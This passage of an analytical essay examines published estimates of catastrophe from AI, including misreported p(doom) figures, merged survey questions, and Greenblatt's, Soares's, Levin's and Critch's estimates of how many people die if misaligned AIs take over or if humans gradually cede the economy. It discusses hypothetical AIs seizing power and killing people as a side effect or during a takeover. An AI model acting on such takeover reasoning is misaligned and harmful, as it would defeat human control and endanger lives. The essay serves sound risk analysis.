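Even so, this is the closest he came in those passages to giving a number for deaths. In 2023 he put the probability of mass death at 20%, with nearly half of that from causes he wouldn't have blamed on AI. His remark in Toronto therefore suggests that his estimate of deaths from AI itself has gone up, but it doesn't show by how much.

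Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, opened with the remark and gave no odds. Field (2026), in *‘Sock puppets’*, quoted the "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" but left out the definition and the coin flip. Readers of either article had to guess how high the risk was and what would happen to them in a takeover.

*OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* (Wilkins, 2026) distorted the time limits most. Wilkins wrote that a coin toss might be the best odds available for averting a takeover "over the next year or so", but Christiano's coin flip was for three years and for the fastest possible development. Wilkins also reported that Christiano warned AI accidents would become the most likely cause of death within months. In the sentence Wilkins quotes, Christiano was talking about how his listeners would eventually die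 and gave no date.

The phrase in the headline comes from another quotation, in which Christiano gives "maybe 20 percent" for AI misalignment preventing people from living normally within a year, because they are dead or enslaved or because of collateral damage. Gibbs and Field don't report this remark, so it is less certain than the others. If he did say it, it needn't conflict with the roughly 10% he gave Patel for takeover in a year, since collateral damage could account for the difference. But the 20% would then combine at least three outcomes, and the headline mentions only the two worst, death and enslavement.

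A summary can also mislead when all its quotations are accurate. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) quoted Christiano's September statements about loss of control and about most people possibly dying, neither of which used the word "extinction". Someone who read only the headline would count him among those warning of extinction, along with Hubinger, who had given a number for it.

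### A question with two outcomes in it

Survey questions can merge outcomes too, as AI Impacts did in 2023 when it asked about extinction or a similar loss of power. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 people who agreed to have their answers published, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%.

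An answer of 25% is compatible with any probability of extinction from zero to 25%. One respondent commented that they put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that disempowerment might not make the future bad.

The respondents also disagreed about what counts as disempowerment. One excluded futures in which considered human preferences still had a major influence, even if humans as they exist today were gone. Another counted only futures in which few or none of our values survive. A third wondered how much control most people have over their time even now. Some of the spread between 5% and 95% must come from these kinds of differences, but we can't tell how much from the answers.

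The question also didn't mention AI. One person said that most of their probability came from the effects of new technology more generally, and gave nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation as an example. It was also unclear whether a permanent human dictatorship would count as disempowerment. That possibility mattered to the group, because 43 of the 59 wanted more resources to go towards preventing AI-enabled takeovers by humans. On average, they leaned slightly towards putting fewer resources into preventing takeovers by misaligned AI. They may have thought human takeovers were more likely, or only more neglected, which is the reason one respondent gave for their own ratings. Separate probabilities for the two kinds of takeover would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

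A later survey that asked about extinction alone couldn't fully repair this, because medians don't subtract. Suppose three people split their totals as follows:

| Person | Extinction | Disempowerment without extinction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| B | 20% | 5% | 25% |
| C | 5% | 30% | 35% |
| Median | 5% | 25% | 25% |

Subtracting the median extinction estimate from the median total gives 20%, but the median disempowerment estimate is 25%. Subtraction works for means if the same people answer both questions and count disempowerment only when humans survive.

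Readers who see a merged number tend to assume which outcome it refers to. In one online discussion, somebody cited a study by the Forecasting Research Institute as showing that superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, had an average p(doom) of 0.12%. A participant in the study objected that the question had been about literal extinction, and gave their own p(doom) as 20–30%, with extinction below 5%. This astonished another reader, who had always taken p(doom) to mean extinction and had assumed that losing control to AI would lead to extinction anyway.

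Someone then looked up the question and found that the participant had described it too narrowly. The question also covered a collapse that kept the world's population below a million, or its annual output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. It still left out a takeover in which AIs keep several million people alive in a working economy, so readers can't tell from the 0.12% how likely these forecasters thought such a takeover was. The study had also deliberately recruited sceptics about AI risk, so its average couldn't represent superforecasters in general.

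### The case for one number

People still give single numbers partly because it is quick. An interviewer can get one in a sentence, whereas Christiano's breakdown needed several definitions and then a long series of replies to readers.

A single number also shows how worried someone is. In his September statement, Christiano described his 4% and 15% as a way of "communicating roughly how big I think the problem is", and said that he had no model that would give precise or stable estimates. Axios observed that inside an AI lab a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. A rough number may be enough for somebody deciding whether the subject deserves attention at all, since a 10% chance of takeover and a 10% chance of extinction are both good reasons to worry.

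Axios reports that people outside the labs increasingly hear p(doom) as a safety alarm. It compares this to a head of safety at Boeing announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Passengers know roughly what a catastrophe on an aircraft involves, but people who hear a p(doom) of 10% don't know which outcome the speaker means unless the speaker names it.

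Naming the outcome takes little extra time. Constantin included the outcome, the period and the number in a headline about as long as Al-Sibai's. In the article below it, Constantin gave the higher odds for development without precautions.

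## How many people die if AIs take over

Christiano's 2023 figures suggest that about half of AI takeovers would kill most people, but he published little of his reasoning for that split. Ryan Greenblatt made the most detailed public estimate in 2025, in notes for Redwood Research. If misaligned AIs (AIs that act against their developers' intentions) take over, he guesses that about 50% of people die in expectation and that extinction is about 25% likely.

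The 50% is the average share of people killed in a takeover. Greenblatt estimates that a quarter of takeovers kill everyone and the rest kill about 35% of people on average. The average would also be 50% if half of takeovers killed everyone and the other half killed no one.

Both numbers are conditional on a takeover. A reader on LessWrong warned him that people who skimmed his conclusion might miss this condition, and he agreed to add it. The conclusion in the copy on Redwood Research's site still gives "a ~25% chance of extinction" in a sentence that doesn't mention takeover.

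### What he counts as death

Greenblatt's definition of takeover excludes cases where AIs gain power through deals with people and mostly keep those deals. This probably raises his estimate of how many people would die in a takeover, since AIs that keep their deals would presumably kill fewer people.

Greenblatt defines death more broadly than usual. He would count people as dead if AIs changed them so much, without their informed consent, that they effectively became someone else. One example he gives is an AI that rewires everyone's brain to approve of it. He treats uploading, which means scanning a brain and running the mind on a computer, as death if the person didn't agree to it and wouldn't be fine with it on reflection. A reader pointed out that AIs might store uploaded minds and never run them. Greenblatt agreed that this would be death, but he thought running some of them would take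 so few resources that AIs with any motive to do it would.

His estimate for extinction also covers a much longer period than Christiano's for mass death (300 years rather than ten), so it would include a slow decline that Christiano's would not.

### The price of keeping people alive

Greenblatt expects AIs in power to expand industry quickly, first on Earth and then in space. If they had no reason to keep people alive, he thinks everyone would die, probably because this expansion would destroy the conditions people need to survive. His estimate therefore depends heavily on how much the AIs would have to give up to prevent those deaths.

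Keeping people alive would mainly delay the AIs. They could expand at full speed until they had enough industry to build shelters for everyone, slow down while they moved people in, and then carry on. Greenblatt thinks the delay would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year. AIs that want as much of the universe as possible would lose something from any delay, because the universe's expansion is carrying distant galaxies out of reach. But this happens over billions of years, so he thinks they would probably lose well under a billionth of everything they could eventually use.

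Keeping the Earth habitable would take more resources than sheltering people, though he thinks it would still probably take less than a billionth of what the AIs have. Keeping people only as uploads might take a trillionth. Giving the survivors a whole star later would use almost nothing compared with the resources lost to the initial delay.

Christiano had already made a similar estimate in a comment under *But why would the AI kill us?*, a LessWrong post by Nate Soares. He guessed that AIs could gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing humans. For comparison, he noted that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year.

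### Where a slight motive could come from

Greenblatt thinks AIs would probably have at least a slight motive to keep people alive. They might intrinsically care a little about people. He thinks training could easily produce a weak preference for respecting what existing intelligent beings want, even if developers aligned their AIs only as far as was commercially useful.

AIs might also spare people for the sake of trade with other civilisations. They might one day meet aliens who would reward them for keeping humanity alive. Greenblatt also includes acausal trade, in which the two parties never meet or communicate, and each acts on a prediction of what the other will do. For example, a distant civilisation that kept control of its own AIs might be willing to build some of what our AIs value, but only if it predicts that they will spare us. If our AIs expected this, they would have a reason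 to spare us.

Christiano gave another version of the idea, in which humans who kept control of their AIs could run simulations where AIs wrongly believe they have defeated humanity, and reward the ones that behave kindly. An AI that had just taken over couldn't be sure it wasn't in one of these simulations. He also mentioned evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), in which an agent treats its own choice as evidence of what similar agents elsewhere will choose, so it has a reason to act as it would like them to act.

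In answer to a reader's question, Greenblatt guessed that 60% of his case rested on trade and 40% on AIs caring about people for their own sake.

A slight motive to protect people might still not be enough. The AIs might be too impatient to accept even a month's delay. Several of them might be in an industrial race, so that any AI that stopped to protect people would lose a large share of its resources to the others. Or they might never get round to it, just as people and organisations rarely act on their smallest priorities.

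### From 85% to 25%

Greenblatt puts the chance of at least a slight motive at perhaps 85%, and the chance that such a motive isn't enough at around 20%. The chance that a motive exists and is enough is then

0.85 × (1 − 0.20) = 0.68

which he rounds to 70%. He also gives a 30% chance that the AIs have a much stronger motive and would spend more than a thousandth of their resources on keeping people alive. This would probably overcome the obstacles, so he lowers the 20% to 15%. The product rises to 0.85 × 0.85, or 72%, leaving a 28% chance that people aren't protected from industrial expansion. Some AIs might not want to expand quickly in the first place. After allowing for that, he arrives at a 25% chance that expansion kills a high fraction of people, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

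He doesn't show how he got the 15% for extinction. It equals the chance that the AIs have no motive to spare people (100% minus 85%), which may be a coincidence. If it isn't, he is assuming that some people survive whenever the AIs have such a motive but it isn't enough. That is hard to justify for AIs in an all-out race.

He estimates that expansion kills about 30% of people in expectation. Extinction contributes 15 percentage points. Another 7 points come from the 10% of takeovers in which expansion kills a high fraction of people but not everyone, which implies about 70% die in those cases. The last 7 or so come from the remaining 75% of takeovers, where an average of about 9% of people must die.

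### AIs that want people dead

Some AIs might want to kill people, or to do something to them that Greenblatt counts as death. Humans feature heavily in training, so an AI could end up with odd preferences about them. Another party might also pay the AI to harm people, or to threaten to. Greenblatt estimates an 8% chance that these motives lead to many deaths and a 4% chance that they lead to extinction. His estimates are low partly because he thinks an AI that reflected on its aims would probably end up caring about something less specific than what happens to the humans alive at the time.

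### Deaths during the takeover

The takeover itself could kill almost nobody or a majority of humanity. Greenblatt expects more deaths if the AIs are relatively weak, because it would be harder for them to be sure of winning without killing their opponents. Failed takeover attempts and efforts to hold on to incomplete power could also be deadly. But the AIs might need human allies for a while, which could reduce deaths. He guesses that the takeover kills 25% of people in expectation and has a 5% chance of causing extinction, in cases where industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction.

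This guess was based partly on human coups, which usually kill only a small fraction of a country's people. Readers replied that coup leaders want a population to rule and a country that others will trade with, while AIs might need neither. Greenblatt still thought that AIs could have good reasons to avoid mass killing. In *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast published in 2025, AIs gain control gradually. He argued that killing many people early in the story would only have provoked a response, and that doing so near the end would hardly have affected the AIs' chances of success.

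One reader thought this didn't fit well with Greenblatt's other views. An AI could ignore human resistance if it became vastly more capable than everyone else almost overnight, but Greenblatt thinks such a sudden jump is relatively unlikely. If the rise were more gradual, people would pose a greater threat to AIs. Greenblatt replied that a gradual rise also lets AIs build up control over time.

### Checking the sums

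| Source of death | High fraction die | Extinction | Expected share killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% | about 30% |
| AIs that want people dead | 8% | 4% | not given |
| The takeover itself, if expansion doesn't cause extinction | not given | 5% | about 25% |
| All sources | not given | about 25% | about 50% |

The three extinction figures add up to 24%, but that slightly overstates the total. The 5% for the takeover applies only to the 85% of cases where expansion doesn't wipe everyone out. If the 4% is independent of the other causes, the total is

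1 − (0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95) = 22%

If every AI that wants people dead would have killed everyone through its expansion anyway, the total falls to 19%. Greenblatt's "about 25%" is therefore rounded up, but the difference hardly matters for guesses this rough.

For takeovers without extinction, he says that around 35% of people die. His other figures give nearly the same result. Expansion kills about 16% of people on average in these cases (14 percentage points spread over the 85% of takeovers where it doesn't cause extinction), and the takeover itself kills about 21% (20 points over 95%). AIs that want people dead add about 3%, assuming that they kill 70% of people when they kill many but not all. If the three causes are independent, the share of people who survive all of them is 0.84 × 0.79 × 0.97, or 64%, so 36% die. The overall average is then

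0.25 + (0.75 × 0.35) = 0.51

which agrees with his 50%.

The causes may well not be independent, since AIs that cared nothing for people would also be less careful with lives during the takeover. Then more of the deaths would overlap, and the average would be somewhat lower. The 85% chance of a slight motive is a much bigger uncertainty, because industrial expansion accounts for most of the extinction risk.

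### The case that everyone dies

Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. In 2025 the two published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligent AI built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. Soares gave the podcaster Spencer Greenberg a short version of the argument in *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (Greenberg, 2025). Greenberg had summarised it as the claim that AI "might" harm or kill us, which Soares thought was too weak. If AIs don't care about us at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, he said, "we tend to die as a side effect".

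Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an indifferent AI could take energy from the Earth as well as from the Sun and asteroids. He is replying to people who often suggest that it would leave us alone and use only the other sources. The living world contains useful energy, and an AI that doesn't care about it will take that energy as long as it yields more than collecting it uses. Even if the AI left the Earth alone, the planet would freeze once the AI had enclosed the Sun to capture its light. Humans who had built one superintelligence might also build a second, and the first would have a reason to prevent that.

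Greenblatt agrees that AIs with no motive to keep people alive would kill everyone, but disagrees about how likely AIs are to lack that motive. Soares believes that making an AI care about people even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable and reflects on its values, is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem. *Resources for Chapter 5*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same point and adds that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem, so AIs would have little use for them even as workers or trading partners.

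Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, argues that an AI would not leave Earth its sunlight just because doing so would take little of the AI's resources. Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that built a shell around the Sun to collect its energy would lose only that fraction by leaving a gap for us. The same fraction of businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77, and nobody expects him to hand over $77 just because he can afford it. Even if he spent his money at random, he would run out after fewer than three billion purchases of this size, and there are far more possible things to buy.

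Yudkowsky's analogy to Arnault works against the people he was answering, who thought the size of the solar system was enough to keep us safe. It is weaker against Greenblatt, who agrees that AIs need some reason to spare people and offers several. Yudkowsky himself says Arnault could easily spend the $77 "if he wanted to".

Yudkowsky also argues that people couldn't save themselves by trading with AIs. Economists have shown that two countries can both gain from trade even when one is better at producing everything. But this assumes that both countries continue to exist. If the resources that keep people alive are worth more to an AI than anything people can offer in exchange, the AI does better by taking the resources. He compares people to horses, which were kept in smaller numbers once there were cars. His argument doesn't cover trade between AIs and other civilisations, in which another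 civilisation would give an AI something in exchange for keeping people alive.

### Soares's reply to Greenblatt

Soares, who posts as So8res, began his reply to Greenblatt's notes with a point he thought they agreed on, that a rogue superintelligence would permanently ruin the future and, at best, leave humans as something like zoo animals. But he expected any weak preferences it had about humans to become distorted, so existing people would probably not satisfy them best. For example, an AI that liked having something human-like around might build an optimised replacement.

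He also doubted that AIs would keep copies of people and sell them to aliens. He thought Greenblatt gave this outcome more than a 50% chance, which he considered too high for something so specific. He added that most versions of it involve a step most people would call death. For example, AIs might destroy a person's body and keep a record of the brain, and aliens might revive several copies billions of years later, perhaps after altering the mind.

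The two men could therefore agree about what happens and still disagree about how many people die. Greenblatt would count someone as alive who woke up as an upload and was fine with it on reflection. Soares would say this person had died and mention the afterlife as a caveat, if at all. This doesn't explain the whole disagreement, because Greenblatt thinks counting all uploads without informed consent as deaths would make little difference to his figures. He expects AIs that keep people for their own sake or for trade to respect their wish to stay physically alive.

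Soares and Yudkowsky don't claim to be certain that everyone would die. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, part of the book's online supplement, calls it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone, but says the book's title isn't meant to express complete certainty. It compares the title to shouting "you'll die" at a friend who is about to drink poison, even though a doctor might conceivably save them. In an earlier exchange with Christiano, Soares said he hadn't really tried to quantify his confidence that people would end up dead, leaving aside any copies of them sold to distant aliens, and wasn't sure he would go above 90%.

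### A billionth of everything, or one galaxy

Some of Greenblatt's readers doubted that a slight motive would protect anyone. One of them supposed that to spare the Earth, an AI would have to give up one of the billion galaxies it could reach. That is still an entire galaxy, with perhaps a hundred billion stars, and the AI won't give it up if it values human survival less than what it could do with those stars. The reader compared the AI to a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents, and who buys only peaches rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples.

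The disagreement is about how the AI's preferences work. Let *R* be the resources it can reach and *c* the fraction it loses by sparing people. An AI that puts a fixed value *h* on human survival, measured in resources, spares people only if

*h* > *c* × *R*

so the larger the universe, the more it has to care. An AI that is willing to spend a fixed fraction *f* of whatever it has spares people if

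*f* > *c*

and the size of the universe doesn't matter. Greenblatt meant the second kind of caring. He thinks people often show it. Even someone fairly utilitarian, he argued, probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy, or wipe out an alien species for its resources when leaving it alone would be this cheap.

The reader replied that this may describe humans, or minds whose competing parts bargain with each other, but that it is a poor description of AIs trained by reinforcement learning. Another reader called it "absolutely bonkers" to expect a superintelligence to ignore the scale of what it was giving up, since doing so would damage its abilities in general. Greenblatt answered that an AI's preferences need not depend only on how much of the universe it can use, and that nobody had shown otherwise. This is probably the most important disagreement in the discussion,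 because AIs with fixed-value preferences could sincerely like people and still let them die.

An AI's weak preferences could also work against us, since it might prefer to turn the Earth into something beautiful or economically productive, without people. Greenblatt had included such motives in his 8%, and he noted that an AI could usually do what it liked with the Earth and still keep people alive elsewhere.

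### A reader who puts caring at 10–15%

One reader on Redwood Research's site accepted the basic form of Greenblatt's argument but couldn't give more than 10–15% to AIs having even a slight motive. The reader divided this by source:

| Source of the motive | Reader's estimate |
|---|---|
| Values the AI gets from training | about 1% |
| Acausal trade with humans in other branches of the universe who solved alignment | about 1% |
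| Acausal trade with aliens, or the prospect of meeting them | 5–10% |

These add up to 7–12%, a little below the stated ceiling. The reader thought that developers who could give an AI real concern for humans would have solved so much of the alignment problem that the AI wouldn't have taken over. The reader also thought that any concern for humans that survived in a misaligned AI would nearly always take a degraded form, such as crude simulated people who praise the AI around the clock. The trade with other humans looked weak because a world where AI kills everyone was probably heading for that outcome all along, so humans would have survived in few branches to make the trade. Kind aliens would help only if they minded the loss of humanity in particular and a trillion happy beings somewhere else couldn't make up for it.

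If Greenblatt's 85% is replaced with 12.5% and his 15% chance that the motive fails is kept, the motive exists and is enough in only about 11% of takeovers. Industrial expansion would then kill a high fraction of people in nearly 90% of takeovers, less a small allowance for AIs that don't want to expand. Changing this one input could therefore bring his model's result close to Soares and Yudkowsky's conclusion.

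### Greenblatt's second thoughts

Greenblatt became somewhat less optimistic as he argued with readers. In the comments, he first gave a roughly 50% chance that AIs would care enough on their own to spend a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping humans alive, then 35% in a later reply. He thought trade was about 75% likely to give them enough incentive, if they care about acausal trade and nobody offers more for a different outcome.

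If the 35% and 75% were independent and unconditional, the chance of at least one motive would be 1 − (0.65 × 0.25), or 84%, close to Greenblatt's original 85%. But he agreed that they are correlated, since how common kindness is affects both what AIs want and what aliens would pay for. The 75% also depends on two assumptions that might be false. Each of these lowers the combined chance below 84%.

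The reader in that exchange challenged the second supposition by comparing trade to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God in case he exists. The usual objection to the wager is that many gods are possible and they may want different things. Potential buyers might also differ, with some wanting humanity alive and free and others preferring pristine copies in storage, or a pleasant zoo designed for other purposes. The AIs might prefer to store people as copies because they could sell the copies to more kinds of buyer. Greenblatt found it surprising that the highest bidder would want something that people consider as bad as death.

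In the same reply he raised the chance that expansion kills more than half of humanity to maybe 35%, from the 25% he originally gave for a high fraction of people. He also put the chance of something effectively like extinction at maybe 25%, which matches his original total if it covers all causes. If it covers only industrial expansion, it replaces his earlier 15%, and adding the other two sources brings the total to about 32%.

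His views had probably changed before, too. A comment under *But why would the AI kill us?*, apparently his, first gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people and, if it did, a two-thirds chance that it would kill everyone. A later edit lowered the chance of more than 99% dying to about 20% and put the chance of more than half dying at about 40%.

### Why Christiano expects survivors

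Christiano thinks survival depends mainly on whether AIs care about people at all. Under Soares's post he argued that so little is at stake for the AIs that even tiny preferences would outweigh the resources they could gain by killing people. Humanity spends far more than a trillionth of its resources on protecting the environment, on sparing people it mostly doesn't care about and even on respecting gods it doesn't believe in. AIs might have many reasons to care slightly about the civilisation that created them. He could see the chance of this going down to 50%, "but not 10%", the figure the reader on Redwood Research's site had given.

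In a separate exchange, he pointed out that humans are the only intelligent species we can observe, and that they care a little about weaker creatures. AIs learn by imitating humans, and their training rewards them for treating people well. If their preferences turn out to be a messy collection of many parts, those could easily include some kindness.

Soares answered that there are many ways to care about what weaker beings want, and most of them turn out badly for those beings. For example, an AI could grant people's wishes one at a time until those people had ruined themselves. Christiano thought ordinary kindness would avoid this, because someone who wants to help notices when the other party hates the help and tries something else. After the exchange, Soares leaned slightly more towards thinking that an AI might warp existing people instead of killing them.

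Christiano still gives a takeover about a 50% chance of killing billions of people. He considered conflict between powerful AIs the most likely cause. Moving a few days faster gains almost nothing for AI society as a whole, but it could win a war for one side, so AIs at war might be unwilling to slow down for people's sake. His next concerns were weak AIs that kill many people in order to win, and AIs with preferences that are incompatible with human survival. He thought AIs were less likely to kill everyone for resources simply because they didn't care. Greenblatt, by contrast, considers insufficient concern for people during industrial expansion the largest single source of extinction risk, although he includes races between AIs as one reason the concern might be insufficient.

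### Few deaths or nearly everyone

John Clark Levin, who published a response to Greenblatt in 2026, expects either relatively few deaths or something close to extinction. He gave these probabilities:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Extinction, or a tiny fraction of humanity kept alive in zoo-like conditions | 29% |
| Superintelligence kills more than 1% but less than 99% of people | 8% |
| Superintelligence kills less than 1% of people | 63% |

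One of Levin's reasons is that people would fight back. Greenblatt imagines AIs that care enough to let some people live but not enough to avoid killing a great many as a side effect. Levin thinks people would resist such AIs desperately, and either stop them early or give them a reason to kill everyone. He also expects society's defences to hold up fairly well until they fail, after which deaths would rise very quickly. Air accidents show a similar pattern. Most kill nobody, about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and few kill an intermediate share.

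He also doubts that a rogue AI would calmly calculate how many galaxies it would lose by letting humans survive. Today's AIs often defy people when they are in a state something like delusion or malice, and he expects some of that to persist. An irrational AI might kill everyone even if doing so greatly harmed its own interests.

Most of this is compatible with Greenblatt's 50%, because different distributions of deaths can have the same average. His 35% average for takeovers without extinction could come from a 35% chance that nearly everyone dies and a 65% chance that hardly anyone does. The two men disagree more clearly about industrial expansion, where Greenblatt gives a 10% chance to outcomes that kill a high fraction of people but not everyone.

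Levin says that his figures imply about 89% expected deaths "conditional on takeover", which he describes as significantly higher than Greenblatt's estimate. He doesn't say which outcomes count as takeovers, but the 89% can be reproduced by counting only those in which more than 1% of people die. These have a total probability of 37%. If nearly everyone dies in the first row and half of humanity dies on average in the second, the expected share killed is

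(29 + 8 × 0.5) / 37 = 33/37 = 89%

If this is how Levin got his number, he left out every outcome in the 63% row. Greenblatt would include any of those outcomes in which AIs seized power but spared nearly everyone, and including them would lower the expected share killed. If 29 of the 63 percentage points were such takeovers, Levin's expected share killed would be 33/66, or 50%, the same as Greenblatt's.

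The 89% is comparable with Greenblatt's figure only if Levin thinks that takeovers with hardly any deaths almost never happen. He may think so, since he describes outcomes with few deaths as ones where the superintelligence is either constrained or well enough aligned, which suggests that he wasn't picturing AIs in charge. He also subtracts the lives that AI saves from his death counts, which Greenblatt doesn't do. Across all futures, with or without a takeover, Levin's list implies that about 33% of humanity dies in expectation. Greenblatt's notes contain no equivalent figure because they don't include an estimate of how likely a takeover is.

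## Deaths and ruined futures without a sudden AI takeover

Greenblatt's figures cover only what happens after AIs seize power. Christiano put the chance of mass death without a takeover at 9%, and gave another 15% to futures that people ruin while most of them are still alive. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, put the chance of human extinction at about 85% in a 2024 post explaining why he had co-founded a healthcare company. He attributed more than half of that risk to a slow process in which AIs might do exactly what their owners ask.

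### Two routes to 85%

Critch gives a 35% chance that humanity loses control of one of the first few AGI systems (AIs about as generally capable as a person) and goes extinct as a result. He gives an "additional" 50% chance that people gradually cede control of the Earth to AGI and humanity dies out from pollution, resource depletion, armed conflict or all three.

| Outcome | Probability | Main period | Points in that period | When the last people die |
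|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction after losing control of an early AGI | 35% | Before 2030 | 28 | Before 2040 |
| Extinction after gradually ceding the economy | 50% | 2030–2040 | 40 | 2040–2050 |
| Survival | 15% | | | |

The 28 points are for events that "seal our fate" before 2030, meaning that extinction becomes certain and follows fairly soon. The 28 is 80% of 35, and the 40 is 80% of 50. When Critch quoted a reader the passage about the slow route, the quotation gave 80% of 50% as 44%, but the post now has the correct 40%.

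When the reader asked whether the two routes overlapped, Critch replied that he had made them exclusive. If an AI escapes control and then kills people by covering their farmland with factories, he counts that in the 35%. The 50% covers only worlds where no such loss of control happens. He could therefore add the two, since "one does not generally add probabilities unless the underlying events are disjoint".

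Critch's 50% is his overall probability of slow extinction. His figures imply that the chance of slow extinction if humanity gets past the first danger is 50/65, or 77%. He thinks that people who got through the arrival of AGI would still be more than three times as likely to die out as to survive. Treating the 50% as the conditional probability would understate the total risk of extinction, giving 35 + (0.65 × 50), or 67.5%.

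He also told the reader that he gave an 85% chance of everyone being dead by 2050. The dates in the post account for only 68 of those 85 percentage points. The other 17 would have to come from scenarios that also kill everyone by 2050, though some of these could be scenarios in which people hand over their economies after 2040.

### How people get priced out

Critch separates the industries that build and maintain machines, such as mining, construction, manufacturing and freight, from those that serve people but not machines, such as healthcare, farming and education. He calls the first group the machine economy and the second the human economy. He expects automation to continue until the machine economy can sustain itself without people as workers or customers. After that, it could keep growing even if no one was alive.

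Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, tell a story about how this could happen. Language models take over business correspondence and are so patient that customers get upset when a human answers. Humanoid robots become common. People befriend them, and more and more places grant them legal rights. Politicians all but promise to rubber-stamp what their AI advisers recommend, and the economy improves. Later, some countries let AIs stand for office.

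Robots then enter the workforce as legal persons, and soon they do most of the producing, consuming and voting. In more and more regions, land earns more from solar panels and other equipment for machines than from crops, so farmland disappears. Food runs short, and pollution that doesn't harm machines builds up. Some people protest violently, and the machines kill them. Most of the others starve within a few years.

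Nobody in the story sets out to kill humanity, and several of the steps make people better off for a while. But Critch and Tsimerman take some large steps for granted, especially people giving robots the vote, and they don't estimate how likely any of them is.

Critch's own post relies more on human motives. He expects 1–10% of people to go along with the process knowing where it leads, an attitude he calls successionism. Some would care more about their own goals than about what happens to humanity. Others are angry at humanity for what it has done to the environment, or think of AIs as its children. Based on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, he believes more than 1% of AI developers, and maybe as many as 10%, are okay with causing human extinction to achieve other goals. His estimate is an impression, not a survey result, and people who say such things in conversation might not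 act on them.

If he is right, making AIs obedient would help with the 35% but wouldn't by itself remove the 50%, because an obedient AI would also obey a successionist.

It is unclear whether the slow route counts as an AI takeover. By the end of Critch and Tsimerman's story, machines hold practically all the power, which fits the broad definition. Greenblatt's narrower definition would exclude most versions, because the AIs don't flagrantly defy their developers and they gain much of their power through trade. Critch could therefore honestly give a probability of takeover near 35% or near 85%, depending on the definition.

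### Would something faster kill people first?

The same reader doubted that the slow route would have time to finish. They thought technology that can run an economy without people would probably also make attack much easier than defence. Somebody would then kill everyone quickly, on purpose or by accident, long before the farms disappeared, even if people kept control of their AIs.

Critch said he agreed about extinctions that are complete within a decade, but his estimate also covers ones that become inevitable early and may not finish until 2050. This answers the point about timing but doesn't explain why nobody would use the faster weapons in the meantime. If the objection is right, it mostly moves probability from slow extinction to fast extinction without making people safer. Critch's three outcomes already add up to 100%, so he has no separate category for a plague that terrorists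 release while everyone's AIs are still obedient.

Critch and Tsimerman describe disasters of this kind. In one, states program fleets of drones to retaliate automatically when a rival crosses a line. Each retaliation triggers another, and the war kills almost everyone. In another, robotics companies around the world are fighting their own governments when one company releases a deadly pathogen. It withholds the vaccine as a bargaining chip, but negotiations fail. Christiano's 9% for war, terrorism and similar causes could include either.

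They sort disasters by who meant to kill: nobody, a state, an institution, an individual or an AI. A disaster that fits several categories goes in the earliest one on the list, so the categories are exclusive and a forecaster could add up their probabilities. Critch's 50% wouldn't fit neatly into one category, because a handover driven by greed would count as unintentional but one driven by hatred of humanity would not.

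### Would people let it happen?

Another commenter pointed out that people who would strongly oppose human extinction hold most of the world's money and political power. The harder problem would be getting them to agree that extinction was coming and agree on how to stop it. AI could help with both, and if the process were slow, people would have years to use it.

Critch's post contains a partial answer. He thinks the minority who accept the process will grow more powerful as the machine economy grows, until they die too. The outcome therefore depends heavily on when the majority notices. In the story he wrote with Tsimerman, people protest only after they have lost their incomes and most of their political influence. A majority that protested earlier would be much harder to ignore, and Critch gives little reason to think that nearly everyone would take so long.

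Critch proposes keeping the industries that serve people wealthy enough to lobby on people's behalf. The reader who had asked about overlap wondered how this could work without economic, political or military power. Critch replied that, almost by definition, people must keep some economic or political power to avoid extinction. Another commenter expected the machine industries to buy up all the resources anyway. In a separate discussion, someone suggested asking safe AIs to work out how rival companies and countries could cooperate, but worried that the AIs might be bad at it because the problem is partly philosophical. When the same person asked Critch for a story in which humanity succeeds, he said he didn't have one, but his best guess was that success would need a global system of rules on computing.

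Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the work on *AI 2027*, doubted that the faster danger, an intelligence explosion in which AIs rapidly build better AIs, would be easy to prevent. He said the leaders of all the major AI companies were excited about an intelligence explosion and were using AI in their own research as fast as they could. Some of Critch's readers were more optimistic, and one had argued that prevention would be fairly easy if people were scared enough, which they probably would be.

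Fear has grown since then. According to *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, a 2026 forum post, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including senior managers, signed a statement in July 2026 asking the US government to pace progress. The statement is some evidence against Kokotajlo's view of the companies' leaders, although asking for a slower pace falls far short of preventing an intelligence explosion.

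If Critch came to share Kokotajlo's doubt, his total might hardly change. Suppose he raised his estimate for the fast route from 35% to 60% and still gave survivors a 77% chance of dying out slowly. The slow route would fall from 50% to 31%, because humanity would be less likely to survive the fast one, and the total would rise only from 85% to 91%. The slow route, which he now considers more likely, would become about half as likely as the fast one.

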